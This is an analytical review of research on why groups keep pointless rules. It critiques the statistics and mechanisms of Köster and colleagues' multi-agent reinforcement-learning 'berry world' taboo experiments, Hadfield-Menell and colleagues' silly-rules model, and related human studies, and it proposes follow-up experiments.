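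Such a relapse is very damaging, since a dozen misdirected punishments in an episode lose the group 660 points, more than three times what it would save by keeping one random forager healthy (own arithmetic). If the relapsed populations were among the 15 in the main comparison, they would also have lowered the one-taboo average from then on. Part of the measured gain could then come from a few collapses rather than from faster learning across populations.

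The rewards alone give no reason to expect relapses only with one taboo, and if anything should make them more likely with two. In the earlier example with one taboo, shooting whoever is nearest starts to bring a net gain once each agent has eaten about 20 berries. With two taboos it takes only about 10 (own arithmetic), so agents should have more incentive to shoot carelessly. More practice at telling marked agents from unmarked ones might protect a population against relapse, but the difference could also be due to chance. With 15 populations in each condition, at least five would have to relapse in one condition and none in the other for the difference to reach the 0.05 threshold (own arithmetic, using Fisher's exact test).

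Köster and colleagues urged caution about this result because this kind of training can be unstable. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) still describe deep reinforcement learning as brittle. They studied one proposed cause, a network's gradual loss of its ability to learn, by adding controlled amounts of noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up this loss on the harder tasks, but it could help the network stay adaptable in easier settings. In the most difficult noisy settings, the agents' unstable value estimates became the main cause of failure.

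Bordne and Biedenkapp found that changing how noisy a task is can change how often training breaks down. A second taboo changes how often agents get hit and how often a shot earns a reward, so the relapses may reflect a quirk of the training method and have little to do with norms. Bordne and Biedenkapp's results can't explain the relapses directly, though, because they used a different learning algorithm and did not study norms.

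## Whether practice at punishing explains the gain

The argument that Köster and colleagues make for practice as the cause of the gain has four steps:

1. Enforcement is one skill that serves every taboo, while agents have to learn compliance berry by berry.
2. A second taboo produces more marked agents, and so more practice at punishing.
3. Better enforcement makes punishment swift and sure, which helps agents learn to comply.
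4. The group gains more from all this than it loses by maintaining the extra taboo.

The steps can fail separately. Agents with two taboos might punish better, for instance, and still eat as much poison as agents with one.

### The asymmetry between enforcement and compliance

Suppose a population has learned to punish agents for eating pink berries, and a designer then makes teal berries taboo as well. The punishers don't need to learn anything new, because an agent that eats a teal berry turns the same colour as one that eats a pink berry, and hitting it earns the same 15 points. But foragers that already avoid pink berries must learn separately to avoid teal ones.

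Köster and colleagues' explanation depends on both parts of this asymmetry. If agents had to learn to punish separately for each taboo, practice at punishing agents that ate teal berries would not improve enforcement of the pink taboo. And if learning to avoid teal berries also taught agents to avoid pink ones, the harmless taboo could help directly, without making agents better at punishing.

In the 2021 version, Köster and colleagues wrote that the harmless taboo also gives agents more opportunities to learn about the negative consequences for the punished. For example, an agent might learn that being hit can be related to a recent meal, which is useful whichever berry it ate (the example is an inference). The harmless taboo may therefore help agents learn both to punish and to comply, but help more with punishing.

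### How many more offenders a second taboo produces

If the 24 types of berry are equally common, adding a second taboo doubles how often an agent that eats at random breaks a taboo, from 1 berry in 24 to 2 in 24.

The number of marked agents rises by less than that, because an agent that is already marked can't become more so. Let q be the chance that a berry breaks a taboo, and let h be the chance, over the time it takes to eat one berry, that a stray shot hits the agent and clears any mark. The share of time the agent spends marked then settles at about

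q / (q + h)

If stray shots hit each agent once every 12 berries, an agent is marked a third of the time with one taboo and half the time with two (own arithmetic, with an illustrative hit rate). If hits are rarer, the difference shrinks because nearly every agent ends up marked anyway. If they are very frequent, the second taboo nearly doubles the number of marked agents.

This also affects how much an agent loses by shooting at random. In this example, a random hit loses the shooter about 8 points on average with one taboo but only 2.5 with two (own arithmetic from the berry world's payoffs). The difference could matter a lot at the start of training, when agents first learn to shoot less, because an agent that stops firing gets no more practice at punishing. The harmless taboo may help partly by keeping agents firing until they have learned whom to fire at. This is an inference that Köster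 and colleagues do not discuss. If it is right, reducing the loss from a misdirected shot early in training should bring some of the same benefit without a second taboo.

The training curves show more offences and more punishment early on with two taboos. But the punishment count alone can't show that agents had become more skilled, since even clumsy punishers will hit more offenders when more are around.

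The second taboo also makes the pink berry's penalty harder to learn. Every correct punishment follows a pink berry when there is one taboo, but about half follow a harmless berry when there are two, and the punished agent can't see its own mark, so it can't tell when it was marked. In the example above, the chance that a pink berry puts a new mark on the agent also falls from two thirds to a half, because the agent is more often marked already (own arithmetic). If enforcement were equally good in both conditions, we would expect agents with two taboos to be slower to give up pink berries. They spent less time poisoned, so something must have more than offset this added difficulty, and better enforcement is the obvious candidate.

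### What swift and sure punishment does

Köster and colleagues point out that trial-and-error learning works better when a reward or punishment follows an action quickly and reliably. When enforcement is poor, many agents that try a taboo berry go unpunished, and others are punished long afterwards.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If an agent's neighbours punish it with probability s, after a delay of d steps, the expected punishment discounted to the moment of eating is

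s × 35 × 0.99^d

As an illustration, suppose unskilled neighbours punish 30% of offences and take 80 steps to do it. The expected punishment is then worth about 4.7 points, just over the 4 points the berry earns. If skilled neighbours punish 90% of offences within 10 steps, it is worth about 28 points, six times as much (own arithmetic).

The skilled neighbours also make the cause of a punishment easier to find. An agent that eats every ten steps eats about seven other berries during an 80-step delay before punishment, but hardly any during a 10-step one. The berry and the punishment also have a 90% chance of falling in the same training sequence with a 10-step delay, compared with 20% with an 80-step one (own arithmetic, again assuming random cuts between sequences).

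*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) helps explain why the berry agents depend so heavily on their neighbours. In its experiments, agents learned the content of norms without any punishment or approval. The paper distinguishes between sanctions as evidence that a norm exists and sanctions as a motive to comply with it. Agents in the berry world can get that evidence and motive only from sanctions.

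In the berry world, enforcement therefore came before compliance. The order may be different in people, as *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes early enforcement as building on early compliance. People like what is familiar, and in most communities approved behaviour is also common, so someone who sees an unfamiliar act may feel uneasy and treat the actor less kindly. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a child grows up among people who already follow and enforce norms, while the berry agents all start as novices. This suggests that the berry world's order may hold only for groups that have to develop enforcement from nothing.

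### Populations that punished more early on

If better enforcement leads to compliance, populations that happen to punish more at first should be healthier later. Köster and colleagues tested this by comparing populations within the same condition. For each population, they measured the average number of punishments per episode during the first 200 million training steps and the time agents spent poisoned during the next 200 million.

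With one taboo, the correlation between punishment and poisoning across the 15 populations was −0.79 (p = 0.0004). A correlation of −1 would mean that poisoning fell in a perfectly straight line as punishment rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39 (p = 0.15), which chance could easily produce.

Early punishment thus accounts statistically for about 62% of the variation in later poisoning with one taboo, and about 15% with two. These estimates are imprecise because each correlation is based on only fifteen populations. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.93 to −0.47 with one taboo and from −0.75 to +0.15 with two. The difference between the two correlations is not significant (p ≈ 0.11), so the relationship may be equally strong in both conditions. The percentages, intervals and p-value are this report's own calculations.

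In the 2021 version, Köster and colleagues reported a stronger correlation for two taboos, −0.5 with a p-value of 0.057. The figure for one taboo was the same as in the final paper. The change makes the evidence from the silly-rule condition look weaker, and they give no reason for it.

They suggested in 2021 that the correlation might be weaker there because the second taboo raises punishment in every population, which leaves less variation between populations. With a narrower range of punishment, random differences in poisoning obscure more of the relationship, even if each extra punishment does just as much good. Diminishing returns could also weaken the correlation, since a population that already punishes often may gain little by punishing more, though this is an inference. Either explanation would fit the practice account, but the data can't rule out that early punishment made no difference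 among populations with two taboos.

Köster and colleagues warn that the correlations could be confounded, since agents constantly react to one another. For example, some populations might learn faster than others, perhaps because of lucky starting weights. Those populations would quickly become good at punishing, and soon afterwards at avoiding pink berries, even if neither skill helped the other.

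Differences in activity are another possible confounder, but they would work in the opposite direction. Agents that move around more will eat more pink berries, which means both more punishment and more poisoning. This should make the correlation positive, so differences in activity can't explain why it is strongly negative with one taboo (an inference). It would also help to know whether the researchers counted hits on unmarked agents as punishments, which they do not specify.

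### Testing agents one at a time

To deal with the entanglement, Köster and colleagues used their tests of single agents in an empty room. They copied every agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and placed one object, either a berry or another agent, in front of each copy. The copies could act but no longer learn. A trial ended when the copy ate the berry or shot the other agent, or after 30 steps if it did neither. The researchers took a shorter trial as a sign of a stronger tendency to interact with the object.

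The seven possible objects were the pink berry, the harmless berry that is taboo in the silly-rule condition, four ordinary berries and a marked agent. The researchers repeated each test 20 times and averaged the results over all 12 agents in a population. That makes 4,800 trials per population for each object (own arithmetic), but only one independent data point per population at each stage of training.

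Agents trained with two taboos shot the marked agent sooner and avoided the pink berry more strongly than those trained with one. Köster and colleagues plotted both differences with standard errors but did not report a significance test for either.

Every agent in these tests faced the same single target, so agents with two taboos can't have punished faster merely because more offenders were nearby, a possibility the punishment count left open. They must have learned something different.

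The tests also provide some evidence that agents learn compliance separately for each berry. Köster and colleagues report that agents learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry in the silly-rule condition, where eating it led to punishment. In the important-rule condition, learning to avoid pink berries apparently didn't make agents avoid the harmless taboo berry too. The researchers don't compare how quickly agents from the two conditions ate the four ordinary berries, which could show whether having two taboos made agents slower to eat any berry.

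They then repeated the correlations for the same two periods of training, using the results from the empty room. Populations that shot the marked agent more readily in the first period were less inclined to eat the pink berry in the second. The correlation was −0.86 with one taboo (p < 0.0001) and −0.46 with two (p = 0.085). As before, the evidence of a relationship is strong with one taboo and only weak with two.

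Köster and colleagues present the tests as a way to address the confounding, but the tests remove only part of it. The empty room gives a cleaner measure of what each agent has learned, but each agent still learned it alongside 11 others over hundreds of millions of steps. A population of fast learners would therefore still do well on both tests.

The researchers controlled the number of taboos, so we can use the differences between conditions to infer what a second taboo causes. If those differences are real, the second taboo made agents readier to punish and better at avoiding poison. But the researchers did not manipulate how skilled the agents were at punishing, so the claim that the first effect caused the second rests on the order of events, the correlations and the plausibility of the mechanism.

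Researchers could test this more directly by taking saved copies of agents from the two conditions, stopping them from learning, and putting each group with untrained agents in a world where only the pink berry is taboo. If the untrained agents gave up pink berries sooner among the copies trained with two taboos, better enforcement would have to be the reason, provided the copies behaved alike in other respects. Köster and colleagues already had the copies but report no such experiment.

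The empty-room tests also never included an unmarked neighbour, so an agent that shot everyone on sight would look like an excellent punisher. There is some reason to worry about this, because shooting indiscriminately loses an agent less reward when there are two taboos. Misdirected punishment fell early in both conditions, so indiscriminate shooting is unlikely to explain the later results. But the correlations use results from the first 200 million steps, when some agents may still have been learning to tell the colours apart. Tests with an unmarked agent would show how much of the early difference came from skill and how much from readiness to fire.

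### Whether the gain covers the cost

Even if practice works as Köster and colleagues describe, the group could still end up with less reward, because the harmless taboo continually takes some away. The tests on collective return suggest that the benefit exceeded this loss in the middle of training. They don't show that practice was responsible, because any other cause of better health would also have raised the return.

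A harmless taboo also seems a wasteful way to get practice, since a taboo on a second dangerous food would provide just as many offenders and also protect people's health. Köster and colleagues responded in 2021 that important rules may be difficult to add in the real world, because someone first has to understand what causes the harm, whereas a group can create silly rules as needed. This is a reasonable answer for a group that has already forbidden every danger it knows about. It also implies that harmless rules are no better for training than important ones, and that their advantage is their unlimited supply.

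### The objection from the shared mark

The claim that the same enforcement skill works for every taboo is the most open to challenge, because the designers built it into the berry world. Both taboos produce the same mark and the same payoff for punishing, so a punisher can't tell which one an offender broke unless it saw what the offender ate. Köster and colleagues describe the two rules as "isomorphic" for agents that haven't learned what the poison does.

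A punisher in the silly-rule condition is therefore learning one task, shooting agents of a certain colour, rather than two related ones, and the second taboo gives it more examples to learn from. More examples usually help a learning algorithm, so the faster punishing is much less surprising. It provides no evidence that enforcing one norm prepares anyone to enforce another that looks different.

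Köster and colleagues give a reason to think the transfer is more than an artefact. Much of what an agent does to punish, such as chasing the offender and aiming the beam, takes the same movements whatever the offender ate. People who confront queue-jumpers and people who confront litterers presumably need some of the same skills too, such as choosing the right moment and staying calm (an inference).

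This is a good point about chasing and aiming, but an enforcer normally has to notice the offence first, and that does depend on the norm. Someone who doesn't know a community's dress code can't tell who is breaking it, however good they are at confronting people. In the berry world, the mark shows the punisher who has broken the taboo. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* notes that learning to produce norm-compliant behaviour is generally harder than learning to recognise it. That supports a weaker version of the asymmetry, in which enforcing is easier than complying but enforcers still have to learn to recognise each kind of violation.

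It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better chasing. Every agent has to learn to walk towards coloured pixels to eat, so it gets plenty of practice at moving around without punishing anyone. Punishing offenders adds practice at tracking a moving target and lining up the beam, but it also teaches the agent which colour to shoot, and the shared mark makes that colour the same for both taboos. The empty-room tests can't separate these skills. The researchers placed the marked agent directly in front of the tested agent, so the tests mainly measured whether the tested agent recognised the target and fired.

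Some evidence suggests that people carry habits of enforcement from one norm to another, even when the offences look nothing alike. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to violations of everyday norms, such as swearing at a children's daycare. They could do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them in future or make a derogatory remark. They then saw how other people would react to 22 different violations, and 15 of those reactions were the same type of punishment. Finally, they judged the original violations again.

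Among participants who had mostly seen gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose by 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in each of the other groups. The estimated probability of avoiding offenders rose by 1.4 points among those who had mostly seen avoidance, and that of confronting them rose by 0.6 points among those who had mostly seen confrontation. Each of these two increases was significantly larger than in just one of the other groups. Désilets and colleagues point out that the participants had seen these punishments applied to other violations, so they must have learned something more general than how to respond to a particular offence.

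The study supports the idea that enforcement can transfer between norms without a shared mark. But its participants watched others and reported what they would do, which is different from getting better at punishing through practice. The effects were also small. The participants carried over a preference for one way of punishing, whereas the berry agents have only one way to punish and need to learn to use it well.

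### Separating more offenders from a harmless rule

The harmless taboo adds a rule that protects nobody and also increases the number of marked agents. The practice explanation depends only on the increase, so having more marked agents should produce the same effect even without a harmless rule. Three variations on the experiment would help test this, but Köster and colleagues report none of them in the 2021 version or the 2022 paper.

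The simplest test would be to keep one taboo and make the poisonous berry twice as common. Random foragers would then break the taboo with 2 berries in 24, as in the silly-rule condition. If practice explains the gain, populations should learn to punish about as quickly as they do with two taboos, which would show that a group needs enough offenders but not a second rule. If they learned more slowly despite having just as many offenders, that would count against the practice explanation, and the effect of having two distinct rules would still need explaining. The comparison should focus on how fast agents learn to punish, because more poison would lower collective return however well they learned.

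Researchers could also make both taboo berries poisonous. Agents would have the same two colours to avoid and the same number of offences to punish as in the silly-rule condition. Since agents without the taboo never learned to avoid the poison, agents should learn little from the extra poison, and punishment should develop at roughly the same speed. If it did, the second berry's harmlessness would be irrelevant to learning. If punishment developed faster, one possible reason is that poisoned agents lose less food while chasing offenders. To measure the second taboo's effect on collective return in this world, researchers would also need to run it with only one of the two poisons taboo. That effect should be larger than in the original world, because the taboo would prevent poisoning as well as provide practice at punishing, though this is an inference.

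Neither variation would answer the objection about the shared mark. A test of that objection would give each taboo its own mark, so that eating a pink berry might turn an agent red and eating the harmless one might turn it blue. Punishing either would still earn 15 points. Agents would have to learn separately that red and blue neighbours are worth shooting, but they could use the same movements to chase and aim at both. If they still learned to punish red neighbours sooner than when pink berries are the only taboo, that would be good evidence that skill at punishing transfers between targets. If the advantage disappeared, the original result would have depended on giving agents more examples of one coloured target. Practice could still explain the gain in the berry world, but there would be much less reason to expect a pointless rule to help a community whose members have to recognise each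 kind of offence for themselves.

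## Other explanations of what pointless rules do

Pointless rules could help a community even if enforcing them made nobody better at punishing. In the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, group members either always punish or never do, so they have no skill to practise. Pointless rules help them by giving them more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules.

Hadfield gave a plain version of the argument in The Monkey Cage's *We're going to live in a world of bots* (2018). Following rules is a burden, and people who think everyone else is cheating don't want to be the only ones who comply, so cheating can spread. Everyone therefore watches who follows the rules and who enforces them. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, she phrased the question they want answered as "Are we still playing the game this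 way, or what?" Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule system legible if people can easily tell the answer from what they see. The term comes from robotics, where it describes actions that make an agent's intent easy to read.

### A group whose members can leave

Each simulated group starts with 100 members, some of them punishers and the rest non-punishers. They all know the rules and the payoffs, but not how many of the others are punishers. A round goes as follows:

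1. Each member decides whether to stay. Leaving brings a payoff of 0 from then on. A member that has left learns nothing new, so it never has a reason to come back.
2. Those who stay form random pairs, and chance determines whether an important rule or a silly one governs each pair's interaction.
3. Punishers pay a cost c to show that they would punish a violation.
4. One member of each pair becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander, again at random.
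5. An outsider, the "scofflaw", obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
6. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing.

If a share θ of the members are punishers, a victim can expect θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 points from an important interaction. Ignoring the points lost to signalling, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

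Members estimate that share from whom they meet:

estimated share of punishers = α / (α + β)

The starting values of α and β represent earlier experience. Each punisher a member meets adds 1 to α, and each non-punisher adds 1 to β. A member that starts with α = 30 and β = 20 estimates the share of punishers at 60%, and would have to meet eleven non-punishers in a row before its estimate fell below half. A member that starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 makes the same estimate, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 40% (own arithmetic). That member may not leave straight away, because staying a little longer could show that its first impression was wrong.

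The density of silly rules, d, is the probability that a silly rule governs an interaction. Silly interactions don't displace important ones, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fit more interactions into the same period. At a density of 0.9, members have on average nine silly interactions for every important one. To keep the important interactions worth the same in total, the researchers adjust the discount factor:

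γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 without silly rules, it rises to 0.99 when their density is 0.9, so ten interactions then discount the future about as much as one did before (own arithmetic).

The extra interactions make members' estimates much more reliable. After ten important interactions, a member has met ten partners if there are no silly rules and about a hundred if the density of silly rules is 0.9. If 60% of members are punishers, the chance that fewer than half of its partners are punishers is about 17% with ten partners and 2% with a hundred (own arithmetic, treating partners as independent draws).

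Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the loss from members' uncertainty about their group goes to zero as the density approaches 1. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then permanently decides whether to stay. On average, √(1 − d) of those interactions are important. At a density of 0.99, the member sees 10 interactions, of which 0.1 are important on average, and at 0.9999 it sees 100, of which 0.01 are (own arithmetic). At high densities, the member can therefore learn a lot about the group while risking very little.

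### What happened when confidence fell

Signalling has a cost in the simulations, and in a stable group this made silly rules harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first gave members the 30 and 20 starting values, made 60% of them punishers, and ran 1,000 groups at each combination of cost and density. The more silly rules a group had, the more likely it was to lose members or collapse, because its members had little left to learn from silly interactions.

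The researchers then lowered the starting values to 1.2 and 0.8 but left the true share of punishers at 60%. Members' best guess about their group stayed the same, but they were much less confident in it. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups at a density of 0.9 survived for 250 time steps, where one time step contains one important interaction on average. At lower densities, the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised. The benefit is real, but survival is a weak measure of it because a group needs only two remaining members to count as surviving. Even at a density of 0.9, the average population was 50, half the original number.

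In a third set of simulations, members' confidence fell and the actual share of punishers also fell, to 40%. Members now lost points on average, so they were better off leaving. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps, while those with fewer took considerably longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster collapse as a benefit, which they call adaptability. In these simulations, silly rules helped members find out sooner whether the group was worth staying in, but didn't make them more loyal to it.

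Silly rules bring these benefits only if punishers lose few points by signalling. With 60% punishers, a member gains 0.1 points on average from an important interaction, because it is the victim only half the time. If signalling takes 0.02 points per interaction and the density is 0.9, a punisher loses 0.2 points for each important interaction, twice what it gains. At 0.0005 points per interaction, which the researchers also used, it loses only 0.005 (own arithmetic, assuming punishers lose points in every interaction). This fits their finding that groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly at the larger loss of 0.02. Non-punishers don't lose these points, so punishers would have more reason to leave first, which would make the group worse for everyone who stayed (an inference).

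Silly rules are also informative here only because anyone who punishes enforces every rule. In a community that policed its dress code strictly but ignored fraud, newcomers who judged by how the dress code was enforced would overestimate how safe they were from fraud. In the preprint of the berry study, Köster and colleagues acknowledge that models in which punishing is a single action build in a strong connection between silly and important rules. The shared mark in the berry world builds in a similar connection.

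### Skill or information

Under the practice account, a harmless taboo should help most while agents are still learning to punish, and less and less after that. Under the information account, it can become useful again whenever members have reason to doubt that the group still enforces its rules, for instance after many people join or leave. This should happen even if everyone has been good at punishing for years.

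The two accounts also differ on whether it is useful for a rule to be harmless. A taboo on a second dangerous food would give just as much practice. But harmlessness helps when members are gathering information, because they can see whether a silly rule is enforced and lose nothing if it isn't. They could learn as much about their group from another important rule, but they would risk losing a point each time they were the victim (an inference from the model).

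The practice and information accounts would both predict that the gain in the middle of training fades later, so the fading is only weak evidence for practice. The information account would predict it because a berry population late in training resembles the stable group in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first simulations, where silly rules only reduced reward.

The berry experiment gives better reasons to favour practice. In the other model, information helps agents decide whether to stay in a group, but the berry agents couldn't leave theirs. Their population was the same 12 agents throughout. And in the empty-room tests, agents trained with two taboos shot a marked agent sooner, even though there was no group to observe. Information could still have played some part, since an agent deciding whether to eat a taboo berry does better if it knows how likely punishment is. In the preprint,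 Köster and colleagues described the benefit as "more data—or legibility". The final paper emphasises practice and mentions the earlier simulation as a related account of how one norm can affect another.

### A test with newcomers

An experiment could separate the two by bringing newcomers into a trained population. The newcomers would have to be skilled already, because novices need practice as well as information. Researchers could first train them in many groups that differ in how many harmless taboos they have and whether they enforce their taboos. They would then freeze the newcomers' networks to stop further learning. The newcomers' memory would still work, so they could respond to what they saw within an episode.

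Each newcomer would join a group of trained residents whose learning had also stopped. In half the groups, the researchers would disable the residents' beams. One taboo berry would earn more points than the others, so newcomers should eat it where nobody punishes and avoid it where the residents do. The researchers would add harmless taboos to some groups and measure how soon newcomers made the right choice about the higher-scoring berry.

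The practice account predicts that the additional taboos would make no difference, because nobody in this experiment could get better at punishing. The information account predicts that newcomers would adjust faster in groups with and without enforcement. The groups without enforcement are especially informative because adjusting there means giving up compliance, and practice at punishing gives agents no reason to do that sooner.

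One difficulty is that well-trained residents rarely break taboos. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, punishers show their willingness to punish even when no one breaks a rule, but berry agents show it only when there is an offender to shoot. The experiment would therefore need some agents programmed to offend at a steady rate. *NormGym* deals with the same problem by including in every learning episode at least one resident that breaks the norm. Its newcomers spend 200 steps in an established community and see a red cross on any agent that has just broken the norm. Much of the proposed set-up therefore exists already, but *NormGym* always enforces the norm, so newcomers only have to work out what the norm is, not whether anyone will enforce it.

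### Rules as signs of membership

Silly rules may also show who belongs to a group. Köster and colleagues cite an account by McElreath, Boyd and Richerson in which such rules are low-effort signals of membership that help members cooperate. A hypothetical trader in an unfamiliar town, for example, might prefer to deal with someone who keeps the same food taboos, expecting that they also agree on what counts as a fair deal.

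*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) adds that people who follow a rule with no material purpose show allegiance and a general willingness to follow the group's norms. In one of its examples, religious dissenters accepted substantial persecution rather than conform in a conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. The Awá arrows also fit this account, since the ethnographers saw one man's unusual arrows as a sign that he was losing his "Awá-ness".

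The idea that silly rules act as markers overlaps with the information account, since both treat the rules as evidence. But a marker is evidence about the person who follows the rule, while in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model the evidence comes from those who would enforce the rule and is about the state of the whole group.

A group marker is useful only if outsiders behave differently. If a neighbouring people adopted the same food taboo, it would no longer distinguish the two groups, but it would still provide as much practice at punishing and as much information about enforcement. Evidence that groups tend to abandon or modify silly rules that their neighbours copy would therefore favour the marker account (an inference). The berry study can't test this because each population trained on its own, with no outsiders to recognise and no choice of partners. For the same reason, group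 markers can't explain the gain in that study. Köster and colleagues say that their model does not rely on or address competition between groups.

### Rules nobody can tell apart

People may also keep pointless rules because they don't know which ones are pointless. Each generation inherits a great deal of knowledge, such as which local plants are poisonous and how best to settle a dispute between relatives, without the reasons behind it, which is known as causal opacity. For example, some Latin American groups customarily add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which protects against pellagra, a disease that can be fatal, but anyone who had never heard of niacin could easily mistake the custom for a silly rule.

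A rule can start out arbitrary and turn out to be useful. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of religious rules about diet and hygiene, which may have lasted because they happened to protect communities from disease long before anyone understood why.

Keeping every rule can be sensible when people can't tell which ones are useful. In the earlier example, a random forager lost about 200 points per episode to poison, but gave up at most 17 by avoiding one type of berry. If it knew that one of its taboos prevented poisoning, but not which one, it would do better to obey them all than to drop them all, even if about ten of the others were useless (my arithmetic, ignoring punishment).

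Children's behaviour offers some support. They often copy actions that have no bearing on the task, such as tapping a box before opening it, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a study by Ben Kenward, cited by Köster and colleagues, preschoolers who did this regarded the unnecessary actions as the proper way to behave and enforced them on someone else. According to the wider research summarised by Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) in *Reading the Room*, whose own experiments are on language models, children tend to copy such actions because they are unsure how things work and infer that the actions are norms. They also copy less when copying is a burden. If adults are similarly selective, causal opacity should preserve mainly the silly rules that are little burden to follow, and silly rules also need to be this easy to follow to help in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation.

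Causal opacity is part of the practice account as well as an alternative to it. Köster and colleagues say their argument concerns groups that, like the berry agents at first, don't know which of their rules matter. But opacity alone explains only why a group would keep a harmless taboo, not why it would do better than a group without one.

### Why there are so many

Köster and colleagues accept that group markers and causal opacity may play a role alongside practice at punishing, but object that neither explains why there are so many silly rules. They would expect a society to need only a few markers and to have few rules that it kept merely because it had inherited them.

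The objection is fairly persuasive against markers, although a group might want several if outsiders can easily imitate one. It is less persuasive against causal opacity, since a society can't cut its useless rules if it doesn't know which they are. A better argument against opacity is that people keep rules they know are arbitrary, such as what colour to wear to a funeral.

The practice account also does not easily explain why pointless rules are so abundant. Köster and colleagues added a single harmless taboo, which raised reward only temporarily. More taboos would provide more offenders, but a population that already punishes well would learn little from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come closer to explaining the abundance, because some of their most resilient groups had nine silly interactions for every important one. Even there, members benefited only if the burden of signalling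 was small and something had shaken their confidence in the group.

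## How the effect varies with the environment

In the preprint, Köster and colleagues also trained populations in altered versions of the berry world to find out when a harmless taboo helps most. They varied how many agents forage at once, how many types of berry there are, and how long the poison takes to work. They measured the benefit of the harmless taboo in the middle of training, as the average collective return with two taboos minus the average with one. The benefit differed significantly between settings in all three sets of runs, but it didn't rise steadily in any of them, and the design makes it hard to say why it varied.

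### What the researchers expected

Köster and colleagues predicted that the harmless taboo would have a larger benefit with more agents. The world has 396 squares, so ten agents have about 40 squares each and six agents have 66 (my calculation). In a crowded world, agents see more violations and don't have to go as far to punish an offender. The researchers connect this to research on cultural evolution, which suggests that larger groups are better at learning and accumulating culture.

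A harmless taboo leads to unnecessary punishment, so it is more likely to be worth having when agents would struggle to learn about the poison on their own. The researchers' other two predictions were that this learning would be harder with more types of berry and with a longer delay before the poison takes effect. An agent that eats every ten steps eats about four other berries during a 50-step delay and about 14 during a 150-step delay (own arithmetic).

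### What the interaction tests found

| What varied | Settings (default in bold) | Interaction test | p | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per episode | 6, 7, **8**, 9, 10 | F(4,58) = 3.14 | 0.02 | 68 |
| Types of berry | 16, 20, **24**, 28 | F(3,52) = 2.98 | 0.04 | 60 |
| Steps until the poison works | 50, 75, **100**, 125, 150 | F(4,60) = 4.36 | 0.004 | 70 |

(The last column is own arithmetic.)

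An interaction test checks whether the benefit differs between settings by more than chance would explain. Its F statistic compares the variation between settings with the variation among populations trained in the same way, and it averages about 1 if the benefit is really the same in every setting.

A significant interaction means that the harmless taboo's effect varied between settings, not that the taboo helped in all of them. For example, the interaction would be equally strong if the taboo raised collective return by 300 points with a long delay and by 100 with a short one, or if it raised the return by 100 points with a long delay and lowered it by 100 with a short one.

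The test also doesn't depend on the order of the settings, so swapping the results for 50 and 125 steps would leave F unchanged. It can therefore show that the delay makes some difference, but not that the benefit grows with the delay, as predicted. Based on the averages, Köster and colleagues say that the benefit tends to be larger with more agents, more types of berry and longer delays, but that in each case it sometimes falls from one setting to the next. With group size, for example, it was largest at the default of eight agents, not at ten.

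### How large the benefit was in each setting

Köster and colleagues plotted the benefit for each setting but did not give the values in the text. The test statistics allow some rough inferences.

The second number in brackets after F is the number of populations minus the number of combinations of condition and setting. Five group sizes and two conditions make ten combinations, so 58 implies 68 populations. If the default setting accounts for 30 of these, 15 per condition, that leaves 38 for the other eight combinations, or about five each. The same calculation gives exactly five for each non-default combination in the other two analyses. These counts are an inference, but the numbers fit it well.

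Given those group sizes and the F-values, the benefit must have differed between the best and worst settings by at least 1.7 standard deviations for group size, 1.5 for types of berry and 2.0 for the delay. These figures are this report's own calculations, in the same units as the effect size d.

Among the group sizes, the benefit was largest with eight agents. If it was zero or more at every other size, it must have been at least 1.7 standard deviations at eight. In the individual time bins, it was between 0.9 and 1.4 there. Averaging three bins could raise it to 1.7 only if a population's returns in neighbouring bins were almost unrelated, which seems unlikely. So populations with two taboos probably did worse on average than those with one in at least one group size. This assumes a similar spread in every setting. With about five populations per condition, such a deficit could easily be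 due to chance.

Five populations per condition are also too few to establish a benefit in any one setting. At that sample size, a difference has to reach about 1.46 standard deviations to be significant at the 0.05 level (own arithmetic). Even the largest effect in the default setting, 1.4 standard deviations, would have fallen just short.

### How much depends on the default setting

The same 30 default populations probably make up 43% to 50% of the data in each analysis (own arithmetic). If the harmless taboo did unusually well in those populations by chance, all three interactions would look stronger than they should. The three results are therefore not independent evidence that the environment matters. Correcting for three tests also lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017, which only the result for the delay meets.

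The choice of time window also favours the default setting. Köster and colleagues measured every setting in the three time bins where the default had shown a significant benefit. They defend this choice as "orthogonal" to the hypothesis, meaning that it shouldn't affect whether the benefit varies between settings.

They are right about part of the hypothesis, because picking the best window for eight agents doesn't favour ten agents over six. If they had tested for a straight-line trend, an inflated result at the default would not have tilted the line for group size or delay, because the default is in the middle of both ranges. It would have tilted the line slightly upwards for types of berry, because the default of 24 is above the middle of that range. But the test they reported responds to any difference between settings, including a peak at the default, so the choice of window can affect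 it.

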